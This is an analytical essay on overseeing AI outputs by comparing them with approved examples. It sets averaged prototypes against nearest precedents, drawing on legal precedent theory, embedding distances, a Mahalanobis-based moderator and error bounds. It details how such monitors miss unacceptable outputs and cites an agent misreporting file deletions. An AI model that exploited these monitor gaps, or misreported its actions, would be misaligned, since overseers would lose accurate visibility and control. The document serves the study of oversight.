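# Prototype and nearest-precedent judgments in the oversight of AI outputs

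## Judging AI outputs by approved examples

Behavioral oversight of an AI system means judging the system by its outputs, without inspecting its internal computations. The overseer may be a person, a program or another language model. It accepts each output or flags it, which usually means holding the output back or sending it to someone for review.

A chatbot's output is a reply, but an agent also carries out tasks by operating software tools, so its reply is only part of its behavior. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of agents, represents an agent's run as an ordered sequence of user requests, tool calls, tool results and replies, because the reply alone obscures what the agent did. For example, an agent can report that it tidied a folder when it actually deleted half the files.

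The overseer can judge a new output by applying written rules or by comparing it with past outputs that someone has judged acceptable. Those past outputs form the approved set, and each serves as a precedent.

### Where written rules run out

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave. When Anthropic presented a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that specific rules make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, but warned that models can apply them poorly in situations nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a comparison with law, where a written constitution cannot foresee every case and governments also need rulings on particular ones. The Model Spec therefore includes short examples, usually a compliant and a non-compliant response to the same hard prompt.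 In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response supplies the plan, while the non-compliant one first presses the user to justify the venture ethically.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, connects this difficulty to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's description of natural language as "irreducibly open textured". A rule has a core of clear cases and a fringe of cases that its words do not settle, and no drafter can foresee every case in the fringe.

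Experiments with language-model judges give some idea of how wide the fringe is. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models the complete Model Spec and asked whether responses complied with it. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. The researchers wrote the scenarios to set one value against another, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

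*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five open models judged real conversations against 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution, one rule at a time. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the conversations. Unanimity is a strict standard, since one dissenter in five is enough to break it. Disagreement tended to fall when the researchers told the models how to read a rule, for instance narrowly or broadly. Clearer drafting and guidance therefore help, but somebody still has to settle the cases that the drafting doesn't cover.

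Approved examples record how earlier questions were settled. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to build a collection of them for legal advice. They gathered 33 questions, many from an online forum, and asked 20 legal experts which kinds of AI response would be appropriate and which facts would change their minds. The next steps are for a language model to write versions of each question that vary those facts, and for members of the public to rate the possible responses. The researchers meant the cases to complement high-level rules, and they acknowledged that a new question may have no close precedent in the collection.

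Examples also vary in how much they help with difficult cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, calls for good judgment in situations that a model's instructions do not address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) objected that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about the difficult cases. The same objection would apply to a set of approved examples full of easy cases.

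### From resemblance to distance

An overseer who works from precedents has to say what makes two outputs alike. Caputo cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that any two cases are alike and different in infinitely many ways, so the comparison depends on which similarities count. For example, two emails can have nearly the same wording, but only one may go to someone entitled to the attachment.

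Software usually measures similarity with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or an image. A trained model called an encoder produces these lists so that similar items lie close together. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) compared four encoders that turn a response into between 384 and 2,048 numbers. These numbers serve as coordinates, so the overseer can measure the straight-line distance between two outputs as on a map. Many systems instead use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust The Typical* that if every list is scaled to length 1, the squared distance equals 2 × (1 − cosine similarity), so the two measures put pairs of outputs in the same order.

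The encoder determines which similarities count. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which proposes monitoring agents against a stored record of normal reasoning, notes that updating the encoder therefore invalidates the record, and the institution must recompute all of it.

### Thresholds and errors

To turn a distance into a verdict, the overseer must set a threshold and flag any output whose distance exceeds it. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the overseer flags an acceptable output, and a miss occurs when it accepts an unacceptable one. A looser threshold causes fewer false alarms but more misses, and a tighter one does the opposite.

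Recall is the share of unacceptable outputs that the overseer flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are unacceptable. F1 combines them into one number, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that looks for resemblance to suspect text rather than approved text, but error rates are calculated the same way for both. Later actions confirmed that an unauthorized instruction was still influencing the agent in 19 outputs. At a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail missed eight of these and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, including all 30 that quoted text or followed a template. Recall was therefore 11 out of 19, or 58%, and the false-alarm rate was 36%. Across both groups, only 11 of 81 flags were correct, giving a precision of 14% and an F1 of 0.22. With the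 same guardrail, precision would have been even lower if unacceptable outputs had been rarer.

Overseers often choose the threshold from approved outputs alone. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that scores each successful agent run by its departure from the mean of the successful runs, then sets the threshold so that a chosen fraction of them, such as 5%, would exceed it. For the reported results, each run was scored against a baseline that excluded it, because including a run pulls the mean toward it and understates its departure.

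An overseer who has examples of unacceptable outputs as well as approved ones can choose a threshold that catches a set share of the unacceptable outputs, then measure how often it flags acceptable ones. Ganguly and colleagues, for example, report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful items. A threshold set on one dataset is not guaranteed to perform the same on new material. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, one threshold produced no false alarms on the data used to set it, but on the test data it produced 15 and caught only one of the 19 outputs it was meant to catch.

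### The two rules

Call the approved outputs x₁, x₂, … xₙ and the new output z. The prototype rule first takes the average of the approved set, m = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n. With a threshold t, it is:

accept z if distance(z, m) ≤ t

The nearest-precedent rule skips the averaging and looks for the closest match, with a threshold r of its own:

accept z if the smallest of distance(z, x₁), … distance(z, xₙ) ≤ r

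Psychologists have long debated a similar pair of theories about how people sort things into categories. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, observe that from a purely technical perspective the theories differ only in how many points represent a category. Some versions of the prototype rule adjust distance for how widely the approved outputs spread in each direction, and others keep several averages, one for each group of similar examples. *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (2026), which concerns activity logs, uses a version of the nearest-precedent rule that averages the distance to the five nearest stored examples, so that no single example determines the result.

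Both formulas use only approved outputs, a setting researchers call one-class. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) defines the task as scoring how typical a new item is of the safe ones, without reference to any unsafe ones. This setting suits cases where bad examples are scarce or dangerous to collect. *One-Class Classification* (2013), a review of such methods, mentions a project that learned to recognize plant gene sequences from plant examples alone, because sequences from the plants' pathogens were harder to get.

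If the overseer has rejected outputs too, neither rule needs a fixed threshold, because a new output can be compared with both approved and rejected examples. The prototype rule becomes what *Instance-Based Classification through Hypothesis Testing* (2019) describes as the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the examples in each class and assigns the new output to the class with the closer average. The nearest-precedent rule becomes the nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives the new output the label of the single closest example.

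The difference between the settings is larger than it may look. Kadadekar proved that safe examples alone cannot establish whether similarity to their average will rank safe responses above unsafe ones. Let s be the average embedding of safe responses and u that of unsafe ones, with every embedding scaled to length 1. The expected advantage of a safe response over an unsafe one is then

(s·s − s·u) / |s|

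where the dot multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. The sign depends on u, and the approved set contains no information about u. If unsafe responses happen to point more strongly in the direction of s, they will score as more similar to safe responses than safe responses do.

Kadadekar then compared safe and unsafe responses to matched prompts, so that topic could not distinguish them, and measured how often a randomly chosen safe response outscored an unsafe one. Using the safe average alone, this rate was between 0.457 and 0.545 across two sets of human-labeled data, close to chance. Scoring along the difference between the safe and unsafe averages raised it to between 0.588 and 0.738. With a threshold meant to let through 5% of unsafe responses, this change increased the share of safe responses accepted from 6.1% to 17.0% on one set but made almost no difference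 on the other (8.2% against 8.4%). Even 17% is far too low for practical use. Kadadekar limits the negative result to plain similarity to a single average, but an overseer who measures distance to the closest approved output also lacks information about where the unacceptable ones lie.

### A worked example

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, so each output is a point on graph paper. The approved set has nine members. Four lie close together at (2,2), (2,3), (3,2) and (3,3), and another four at (7,7), (7,8), (8,7) and (8,8). The ninth, at (9,2), is far from all the others. An approval like this, given by mistake or for special reasons, is called an outlier precedent.

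The average of the nine approved outputs is (5.44, 4.67), and none of them lies within 2.8 of it. In this example, the prototype rule accepts any output within 4.5 of the average, which is just wide enough to include all nine. The nearest-precedent rule accepts any output within 1.5 of an approved one. We then assume that, of four new outputs, B and D are acceptable and A and C are not.

| New output | Distance from average | Distance from closest precedent | Prototype rule | Nearest-precedent rule | Correct verdict |
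|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5,5) | 0.56 | 2.83 | accept | flag | flag |
| B (8,9) | 5.03 | 1 | flag | accept | accept |
| C (9,1) | 5.11 | 1 | flag | accept | flag |
| D (5,10) | 5.35 | 2.83 | flag | flag | accept |

The prototype rule misses A and raises false alarms on B and D, so its recall is 1/2, its precision 1/3 and its F1 0.40. The nearest-precedent rule misses C, which is close only to the odd approval, and raises a false alarm on D, so its recall, precision and F1 are all 0.50. The higher F1 doesn't show that the nearest-precedent rule is better, because it results from the stipulations. Swapping the correct verdicts for A and B would leave the prototype rule wrong only on D and the nearest-precedent rule wrong on all four.

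The stipulated thresholds are less arbitrary than they may look. *A One-Sided Classification Toolkit with Applications in the Analysis of Spectroscopy Data* (2018) describes Tax's version of the nearest-neighbor rule, which has no fixed radius. It accepts a new item if the item is no farther from its closest precedent than that precedent is from its own closest neighbor. Applied to the nine points, this rule also accepts B and C and flags A and D.

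### Where the two rules part

Output A lies between two groups of approved examples, and whether it is acceptable depends on how the groups differ. If one group is calm replies and the other is urgent ones, a moderately urgent reply is probably fine, and the average reflects something the approvals have in common. If one group refuses refunds and the other grants them, a reply that half does each is muddled, and nobody has approved a reply like that. Output B lies just outside an established group, and the rules differ on whether one close match is enough when the output is far from the approved set as a whole.

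The two rules also give a single approval very different influence. The odd output at (9,2) has one ninth of the weight in the average. Under the nearest-precedent rule, it has its own region, as large as the region around any other precedent, and C falls inside it.

D is a case of legitimate novelty, an acceptable output unlike anything in the approved set, and both rules flag it. Once the overseer reviews and approves D, the rules give different results again. The nearest-precedent rule will accept the next identical output because it now has an exact match. The prototype rule will flag it again because the average moves only to (5.4, 5.2), which is 4.82 from D and still beyond the threshold of 4.5.

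## The case for the average approved output

The average barely moved when the overseer approved output D. That looks like a defect in D's case, but the same low sensitivity to any single output makes averages attractive. Any approved output has features that had nothing to do with its approval. A good refund email may happen to be long, mention a Tuesday and open with an apology, and an overseer who compares new emails with that one alone will treat those incidental features as part of the standard. In an average of fifty good refund emails, most of the incidental features cancel out and the shared ones remain.

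### Why the error of an average shrinks

Suppose that acceptable outputs scatter around a center c, which represents what they have in common. Each approved output is then xᵢ = c + eᵢ, where eᵢ stands for its quirks, and the average of n approved outputs is:

m = c + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

The last term is the error. Let R² be the average squared distance of a single output from c. Squaring the sum of the quirks gives n squared terms that average R² each, plus products of different outputs' quirks, which average zero if the quirks are independent. Dividing the total, nR², by n² gives an expected squared error of R²/n, so the typical error falls in proportion to 1/√n. Compared with a single approval, four halve the error, 25 cut it to a fifth and 100 cut it to a tenth, so the early approvals give most of the reduction.

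The same arithmetic applies when the overseer compares a new acceptable output with the approved set. The new output's expected squared distance is R² from the true center, R²(1 + 1/n) from the average of n approvals, and 2R² from a randomly chosen approval, which has quirks of its own. With ten approvals, the expected squared distance from the average is only 10% more than from the true center. The nearest-precedent rule uses the closest approval rather than a random one, but an approval can be closest because it shares a quirk with the new output.

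This argument works only if the quirks are independent. If one lenient reviewer approved everything, averaging more approvals would not remove that leniency. The argument also assumes that the approved outputs have a single center, which is the more doubtful assumption.

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, tested averaging on images. They took a neural network trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of things and gave it 1,000 unfamiliar kinds, such as coatis and numbats. For each pair of new kinds, they averaged the network's representations of a few images of each, then assigned test images to the closer average. This was right 92.0% of the time with one image of each kind and 98.6% with five, compared with 50% for guessing. Other common decision rules did no better with so few examples. The accuracy depended largely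 on the network's representations, since averaging the raw pixels of five images gave only about 66%.

Laboratory experiments on human categorization mostly use items with few features and give people many examples. According to the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, averages work better than stored examples when items have many features and examples are very scarce, which reverses the usual ranking. The distances from a new item to the individual examples vary a lot by chance when items have few features, but these differences largely even out as the number of features grows. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), which applied averages to the same kind of problem, offers the simpler explanation that a simple built-in assumption works well with so little data.

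### The nearest-mean classifier

The nearest-mean classifier is another name for the nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the closer of the approved and rejected averages. With s and u again standing for those averages, writing out the squared distances and canceling what they share turns the rule into:

accept z if z·(s − u) > (s·s − u·u) / 2

The boundary is flat and runs through the midpoint between the two averages, at right angles to the line that joins them. Scoring an output takes one weighted sum, with the weights given by the same safe-minus-unsafe direction that improved Kadadekar's results.

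The rule therefore needs little storage or computation. A million precedents of 2,048 numbers each, at four bytes per number, fill about 8 gigabytes, while their average fills 8 kilobytes. A new approval x moves the average m of n precedents by (x − m) / (n + 1) and requires no retraining. A nearest-neighbor system can search its examples faster with a good index, but it still has to store them.

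The average also gives the overseer one standard for measuring every output, so the overseer can rank outputs, inspect the standard and notice when it drifts. Under the nearest-precedent rule, two equally ordinary outputs can get different verdicts because a reviewer once happened to approve something like one of them.

How well the rule works depends heavily on the measure of distance. *Distance-Based Image Classification* (Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues, 2013) compared averages with nearest neighbors on 1,000 classes of images, using 1.2 million training images. A method made an error when the correct class was not among its five best guesses. With ordinary straight-line distance, the error rate was 68.0% for averages and 55.7% for nearest neighbors. With a distance measure trained for each method, averages did slightly better, at 37.0% against 39.0%. The nearest-neighbor method usually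 relied on 100 to 250 neighbors, so the comparison is weak evidence about using one closest match.

Mensink and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, rescaling the features according to how the data vary. That alone cut the averages' error rate from 68.0% to 43.8%.

### Distance relative to spread

This kind of rescaling is the idea behind Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an item lies from an average relative to the spread of the data.

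Suppose an overseer checks an agent's reports on two features, their length and the number of files the agent changed. Approved reports average 200 words and 4 files, with standard deviations (a measure of typical variation) of 50 words and 1 file. One new report has 300 words and 4 files, and another has 200 words and 10 files. The raw distance from the average is 100 for the first report and only 6 for the second, because word counts are larger than file counts. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives 2 for the first and 6 for the second, which more sensibly ranks the second as farther from the average.

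Features also vary together. Suppose longer reports tend to go with more changed files, with a correlation of 0.8. If a and b are a report's differences from the average in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation, the Mahalanobis distance D is given by:

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

A report of 300 words on 6 changed files has a = 2 and b = 2, so D² = 1.6 / 0.36 and D is 2.1. A report of 300 words on 2 changed files has a = 2 and b = −2, so D² = 14.4 / 0.36 and D is 6.3. Both reports are equally far from the average in plain distance, but the second has a larger D because a long report on a small change breaks the usual pattern.

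For any number of features, the formula is:

D = √[(z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)]

where Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works.

The theory of Sorscher and colleagues shows why the spread matters even when there are many examples. As examples accumulate, the estimates of the two averages become more accurate. But items also vary along the line that joins the averages, and some will always fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. A classifier can tilt its boundary to avoid many of these mistakes only if it uses the spread as well as the averages.

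Correcting the average with a covariance matrix requires more storage and more examples than using the average alone. For a representation with 4,096 features, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer examples than features, the matrix estimated directly from them has no inverse, so practical systems blend that estimate with a simpler one.

### A moderator built from averages

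Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to chatbot safety in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*. Their Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator classifies a user's prompt as harmful or harmless before the chatbot answers it.

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for every token. The moderator uses only the last token's list, which can reflect the whole prompt. At each layer, it averages these lists separately for prompts labeled safe and prompts labeled harmful. It also estimates a single covariance matrix per layer, shared by both classes, which saves memory and keeps the boundary between them flat.

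A new prompt then has two Mahalanobis distances at each layer, Dₛ to the safe average and Dₕ to the harmful one. The standard formula, which Mensink and colleagues also use, converts them into a probability:

P(harmful) = exp(−Dₕ²/2) / [exp(−Dₕ²/2) + exp(−Dₛ²/2)]

If Dₕ is 2 and Dₛ is 3, the probability is 0.92. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' printed formula omits the minus sign and does not square the distances. As printed, it would give 0.27 here and favor the more distant class. This is presumably an error in the write-up, because a moderator using that formula could not have achieved the reported results.

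In the last step, the moderator multiplies each layer's probability by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A penalty during training pushes many of the weights to exactly zero, so only the informative layers affect the score.

The researchers tested the moderator on eight collections of prompts, using the internal representations of several open models. The table gives the mean F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, for four versions of the design.

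| Distance and layers used | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance, last layer | 77.17 | 77.39 | 83.61 | 74.97 |
| Plain distance, several layers | 83.73 | 80.38 | 85.74 | 78.96 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 86.25 | 84.18 | 89.44 | 85.36 |
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 88.30 | 87.55 | 90.18 | 85.95 |

At the last layer, switching to Mahalanobis distance added between 5.8 and 10.4 points. Using several layers then added between 0.6 and 3.4.

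Alternatives to the moderator include guard models, which are separate language models trained to spot harmful text. The best of them, WildGuard, scored 88.93. The moderator scored higher than WildGuard with OLMo2 but lower with the other three models in the table. Two of the eight collections contain only harmful prompts, so false alarms cannot lower the scores there. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user queries, about 13% of them harmful, the OLMo2 version scored 76.51 and WildGuard 70.14.

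The results support the claim that averages need little data. With Llama-8B, the mean F1 was 82.68 with 100 training examples, 86.18 with 1,000 and about 88 with the full training set. The advantage over other methods had exceptions, as a simpler single-layer classifier scored slightly higher on OLMo2 with 1,000 examples and on Qwen3 with 100.

The moderator was also fast and small. It took about 0.2 milliseconds with every layer in use, while Llama-8B needed about 40 milliseconds just to process a prompt of 256 tokens. Its averages and associated numbers take up less than a megabyte, compared with about 16 gigabytes for a typical guard model.

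With most of the instruction-trained models, the moderator flagged about 1% of harmless prompts across seven collections. Many of these prompts were school mathematics problems or exam questions, which are easy to recognize as harmless. With Llama-8B, it flagged none of the mathematics problems but almost 4% of a set of general instructions. With one model distilled from DeepSeek, it flagged more than half of the exam questions, so an overseer would need to check the false-alarm rate for each model.

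Across the four models in the table, the moderator misclassified 24% of the harmful prompts about social stereotypes and discrimination but none of those about violence or cyberattacks. This may be because a single harmful average captures blatant harm better than subtle harm. The researchers point to another explanation, that human annotators also disagree about the subtle cases.

None of this establishes that averages beat precedents, because the appendices include no nearest-neighbor baseline. They compare the single-layer classifier with logistic regression, a small neural network and two methods that combine many decision trees, and the classifier scored similarly or somewhat better.

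The moderator also has advantages that an overseer of outputs may lack. It learns from harmful examples as well as safe ones, so its success doesn't remove the difficulty that Kadadekar found with safe examples alone. It adds so little overhead because it reads the chatbot's internal representations. A purely behavioral overseer could run each output through a separate language model, but that would add the overhead of running the second model. Chrabąszcz and colleagues designed the moderator mainly to screen prompts, but the method extends further. *TrajGuard* (2026) measures Mahalanobis distances to benign and malicious averages while a model is still writing its answer.

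### Averages and examples of everyday objects

Research on how language models represent everyday objects offers a more direct comparison. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3 70B written descriptions of objects and recorded its internal representation just before it named each one. They tried to sort 962 objects into 23 categories, such as animals and food, using only these representations.

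For the prototype method, they set one object aside, averaged the others in each category and assigned the object to the category with the closest average. For the exemplar method, they compared the object with every other object and scored each category by its members' average similarity to the object, with closer members counting far more. When the prompt included 48 worked examples of descriptions and names, the prototype method categorized 90.87% of the objects correctly and the exemplar method 87.46%. With an older set of category labels, the figures were 92.37% and 88.63%.

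The exemplar method had some advantage because Xu and colleagues tried many values for how sharply similarity falls with distance and kept the best. At that value, an example 0.05 farther away than another counted for less than a hundredth as much, so the closest few dominated. But the method was not a pure nearest-precedent rule. It divided each category's total by the number of members, so one very close match counted for less in a large category than in a small one. That may account for part of the gap.

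The researchers also left out objects that belonged to several categories, along with subcategories and categories of fewer than ten objects. This left fairly distinct groups, which an average can represent well. Acceptable outputs may not form such a distinct group, since a refusal, a poem and a working program can all be acceptable but have little else in common.

### When the average describes no acceptable output

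Output A is almost exactly at the average of the nine approved outputs, so the prototype rule accepts it even if it is the muddled reply about a refund. This is an objection to the whole approach, and using Mahalanobis distance doesn't remove it, because an output at the average has a distance of zero no matter how the data are spread.

A defender of averages can reply that the average is a reference point and need not be a possible output, just as no family has 2.3 children. Empty space around an average is also normal when there are many features. With 384 independent features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, nearly all outputs lie between 18 and 21 units from the average and none lie close to it. An overseer could therefore flag outputs that are too close to the average as well as those that are too far away. In the nine-point example, a lower limit of 2.8 would catch A. In a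 real embedding, however, a muddled reply would also differ from the average in hundreds of other features, so it might not be unusually close to it.

Rejected examples help if they lie to one side of the approved ones, because the boundary between the two averages can then separate the groups, but not if they lie in the middle. If the overseer had rejected many outputs like A, with an average of (5,5), the two averages would nearly coincide, and the nearest-mean classifier would reject five of the nine approved outputs.

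A better encoder might remove the problem by placing granted and refused refunds close together when both follow the same policy, and placing muddled replies far from both. The overseer could also keep a separate average for each kind of reply, but would then no longer have a single standard.

The disagreement is about why approved outputs differ. If they are imperfect examples of one standard, their differences are noise, and averaging is a good way to remove it. If they follow several standards, the differences are part of what the overseer needs to know, and collecting more approvals only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong point.

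## The case for the closest approved output

The nearest-precedent rule draws a separate region around each approved output, and together the regions can take any shape. The approved outputs don't need a common center, so a customer-service assistant's approved set can mix refunds, refusals to give medical advice and scripts that reset a password. The rule also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how many kinds of acceptable output there are, which keeping several averages would.

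Fairness is another argument for the nearest-precedent rule. If a company approved a reply last week and the assistant writes almost the same reply to another customer today, the second customer has a good claim to the same treatment. An exact repeat of an approved output is at distance zero from its precedent, so the nearest-precedent rule always accepts it. The prototype rule can flag an output that has already been approved, as it did with output D in the nine-point example right after the overseer approved it. However, the nearest-precedent rule guarantees consistency only for approvals, because an overseer who keeps no record of rejected outputs may accept an exact repeat of one if it is close enough to an approved output.

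A new approval, even a mistaken one, takes effect as soon as the overseer stores it. Withdrawing an approval works just as quickly, unless other precedents cover the same region. By contrast, removing one output from an average of a thousand changes almost no verdicts. Because the cases are stored outside the AI system, an organization can keep them when it changes models. Feng and colleagues claim this advantage for their collection of cases.

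### Tracing a verdict to a case

When the nearest-precedent rule accepts an output, the overseer can point to the approved output it was closest to, and a reviewer can read the two side by side. If a rule instead measures distance from an average, the reviewer has no comparable example to read.

Lau and Biedermann (2020), in *Assessing AI Output in Legal Decision-Making with Nearest Neighbors*, argue that this comparison is useful even when another method produced the verdict. Precision and recall describe a system's overall performance, but a court usually has to assess one output. They point out that no appeals court would review a decision by looking up how often higher courts had reversed the judge who made it. They suggest retrieving the most similar example from the system's training data and checking its label.

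Lau and Biedermann give the example of software that decides which documents a party to a lawsuit must hand over. Suppose the other side discovers that the software withheld an important document. If the closest training document is similar and the trainers labeled it irrelevant, the training may have been at fault. If they labeled it relevant, the withheld document is probably a borderline case, and even a good system makes some errors of that kind. If no training document is similar, the software had no precedent to work from. Lawyers call a question that no court has decided a matter of first impression, and Lau and Biedermann recommend skepticism about an AI output in that situation. The prototype rule can accept an output despite such a gap, as it did with output A.

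The check is less reliable when outcomes depend partly on chance. Lau and Biedermann also apply it to software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. They would compare the new score with the record of the most similar past defendant and treat a conflict as a sign that the case is borderline. But suppose 30% of people with a certain profile reoffend and the software correctly rates them as low-risk. The most similar past defendant will still have reoffended about 30% of the time, so the check will flag many correct scores as borderline. Looking at several similar past defendants, which Lau and Biedermann also suggest, reduces this problem.

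The software may also pick a closest case that the reviewer would not. Lau and Biedermann mention face-recognition programs that fail to match two pictures of the same actor because of a pair of glasses, and software that detects signs of Alzheimer's disease before people can. A reviewer who sees no resemblance between an output and its supposed precedent therefore has to work out whether the encoder made a mistake or detected a real similarity that the reviewer missed.

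### What unlimited precedents would achieve

In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved a result about the nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the closest approved or rejected example. The result is often cited in favor of relying on the closest example.

Let p be the probability that a reviewer would approve an output with a given embedding. It can be strictly between 0 and 1 because the embedding leaves out details that matter or because reviewers disagree. The best possible rule picks the more likely verdict and is wrong with probability r, the smaller of p and 1 − p. The average of r over all outputs is the lowest possible error rate, called the Bayes error, R*.

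As examples accumulate, the closest one comes arbitrarily close to the new output. If p changes smoothly from place to place, a reviewer would have approved that example with probability p too. The classifier makes an error when the two outputs have different correct labels. Either the new one is acceptable and its neighbor is not, with probability p(1 − p), or the reverse is true, with the same probability. The total is:

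2p(1 − p) = 2r(1 − r)

Averaging this over all outputs gives the classifier's error rate with unlimited data, R₁. Since the average of r² is at least the square of the average of r, the result is:

R* ≤ R₁ ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

The upper limit is never more than twice R*. If the best possible rule errs 10% of the time, the nearest-neighbor classifier errs at most 18% of the time. If the embedding fully determines every verdict, so that R* is zero, the classifier's error also falls to zero, however complicated the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outputs is. The nearest-mean classifier has no such guarantee, because its boundary stays flat however many examples are added.

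By the same mathematics, consulting more than one neighbor can reduce errors. Suppose reviewers would approve 90% of the outputs at every point in one region and reject 90% at every point in another. With unlimited data, copying the closest label gives an error rate of 18%, a majority vote of the three closest gives 12.2%, and a vote of the five closest gives 10.7%. More generally, with unlimited data, a vote of any odd number of neighbors is at least as accurate as copying the closest one.

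An overseer with only approved outputs cannot judge a new output by copying the label of its nearest precedent, and has to set a distance threshold instead. Part of the argument still applies. If new acceptable outputs come from the same source as the approved ones, then with enough approvals nearly every new acceptable output will fall within any fixed distance of a precedent, and false alarms will become rare. Adding approvals does not limit misses in the same way, because the nearest-precedent rule accepts every unacceptable output that falls within the threshold.

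A finite set of examples also weakens the guarantee for the two-label classifier. *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* derives an upper limit on the error for a specific finite set, which equals the earlier limit plus an extra term. The number of examples needed can grow quickly with the number of features. If an overseer divides the range of each feature into ten parts and wants one example for every combination, two features require 100 examples and ten features require 10 billion. Outputs for a given task usually vary in far fewer ways than an embedding has numbers, so fewer examples are needed in practice, but it is hard to know how many fewer.

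Cover and Hart's result also assumes that future outputs come from the same source as past ones. A new version of the AI system or a new group of users can suddenly make that assumption false. The result also limits only the total error rate. It sets no separate limit on misses, which may be much more harmful than false alarms.

### When a past case applies

English and American courts follow the doctrine of stare decisis, which requires them to decide similar cases similarly, but they do not measure how far apart two cases are. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006) note in *Case-based reasoning and law* that the doctrine does not specify how to determine similarity, which can depend on a person's viewpoint and desired outcome.

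A past case consists of facts, a decision and usually the reasons for it. It binds a later judge if those reasons apply to the new facts. If a relevant difference between the cases means the reasons do not apply, the judge can distinguish the earlier case and decide differently, but disliking the earlier decision is not enough. Caputo quotes the legal scholar P. S. Atiyah's view that a system of precedent sometimes makes judges follow decisions they disagree with.

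Suppose an overseer approved an output in which an agent deleted old log files from a test server to free up space. Later, the agent runs the same commands on a server that holds customer records and writes almost the same report. An encoder may place the two outputs very close together because nearly all the words match. A judge would ask why the earlier deletion was acceptable. If it was acceptable because nobody needed the files, the precedent does not apply to customer records.

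A nearest-precedent rule can also miss a good precedent. An approved refusal to guess a child's dose of medicine may support a refusal to guess how much weight a balcony can hold, since a wrong guess could seriously injure someone in either case. But the two replies share few words, so the rule might well flag the second one.

In the 1980s, researchers began building programs that reason more like lawyers. HYPO, which Rissland and Ashley developed for disputes over trade secrets, compared cases along "dimensions", facts that strengthen or weaken one side's claim. One dimension was how many times a company had disclosed its supposed secret, since each disclosure makes it harder to argue that anyone stole it. HYPO sorted past cases by how closely they matched the dispute on these dimensions and chose the best ones for each side. It then produced an argument, a counterargument and a rebuttal.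 A later program, CATO, linked facts to the legal reasons behind them, so it could explain why a difference between cases mattered.

This approach takes much more preparation than an embedding. Somebody who knows the subject has to identify the dimensions, while an encoder can process text on any topic. An overseer of a general-purpose assistant might need separate sets of dimensions for refunds, medical questions and file deletion.

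### Cases without an agreed theory

Caputo argues that alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human values, has the same structure as jurisprudence, the study of how judges should decide cases. Judges and AI systems both extend past decisions to situations that nobody anticipated, and society needs a way to constrain how they do this. Caputo compares training a model on written principles to Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges should interpret precedents in light of principles such as justice and fairness. Caputo compares training on cases to Sunstein's theory, which gives priority to judgments about particular cases.

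Sunstein's main practical argument is that people can often agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reasons for it, which he calls an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, two reviewers may both want an assistant to treat children differently from adults, one because children are easier to manipulate and the other because parents should decide. The argument supports using cases over written principles, but not over averages, since reviewers can also contribute to an average without explaining their approvals.

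However, an unexplained case can be hard to apply. Caputo recounts Hart's example of a man who takes off his hat before entering a church to show his son how to behave. The boy cannot tell from the act alone whether to copy details such as the timing or the hand his father used. An overseer has the same difficulty with an approved output that comes without reasons.

Sunstein admits that analogical reasoning depends on criteria of relevance that it cannot supply itself. One reply is that broad principles can constrain decisions even less. Sunstein's example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court allowed the forced sterilization of a woman. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes used analogies but, in Sunstein's view, really reasoned from a very general idea of public welfare and failed to test it against narrower principles. Sunstein later conceded that choosing between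 analogies requires some theory of which one is better. An overseer therefore needs some account of which differences matter, even with a large set of approved outputs.

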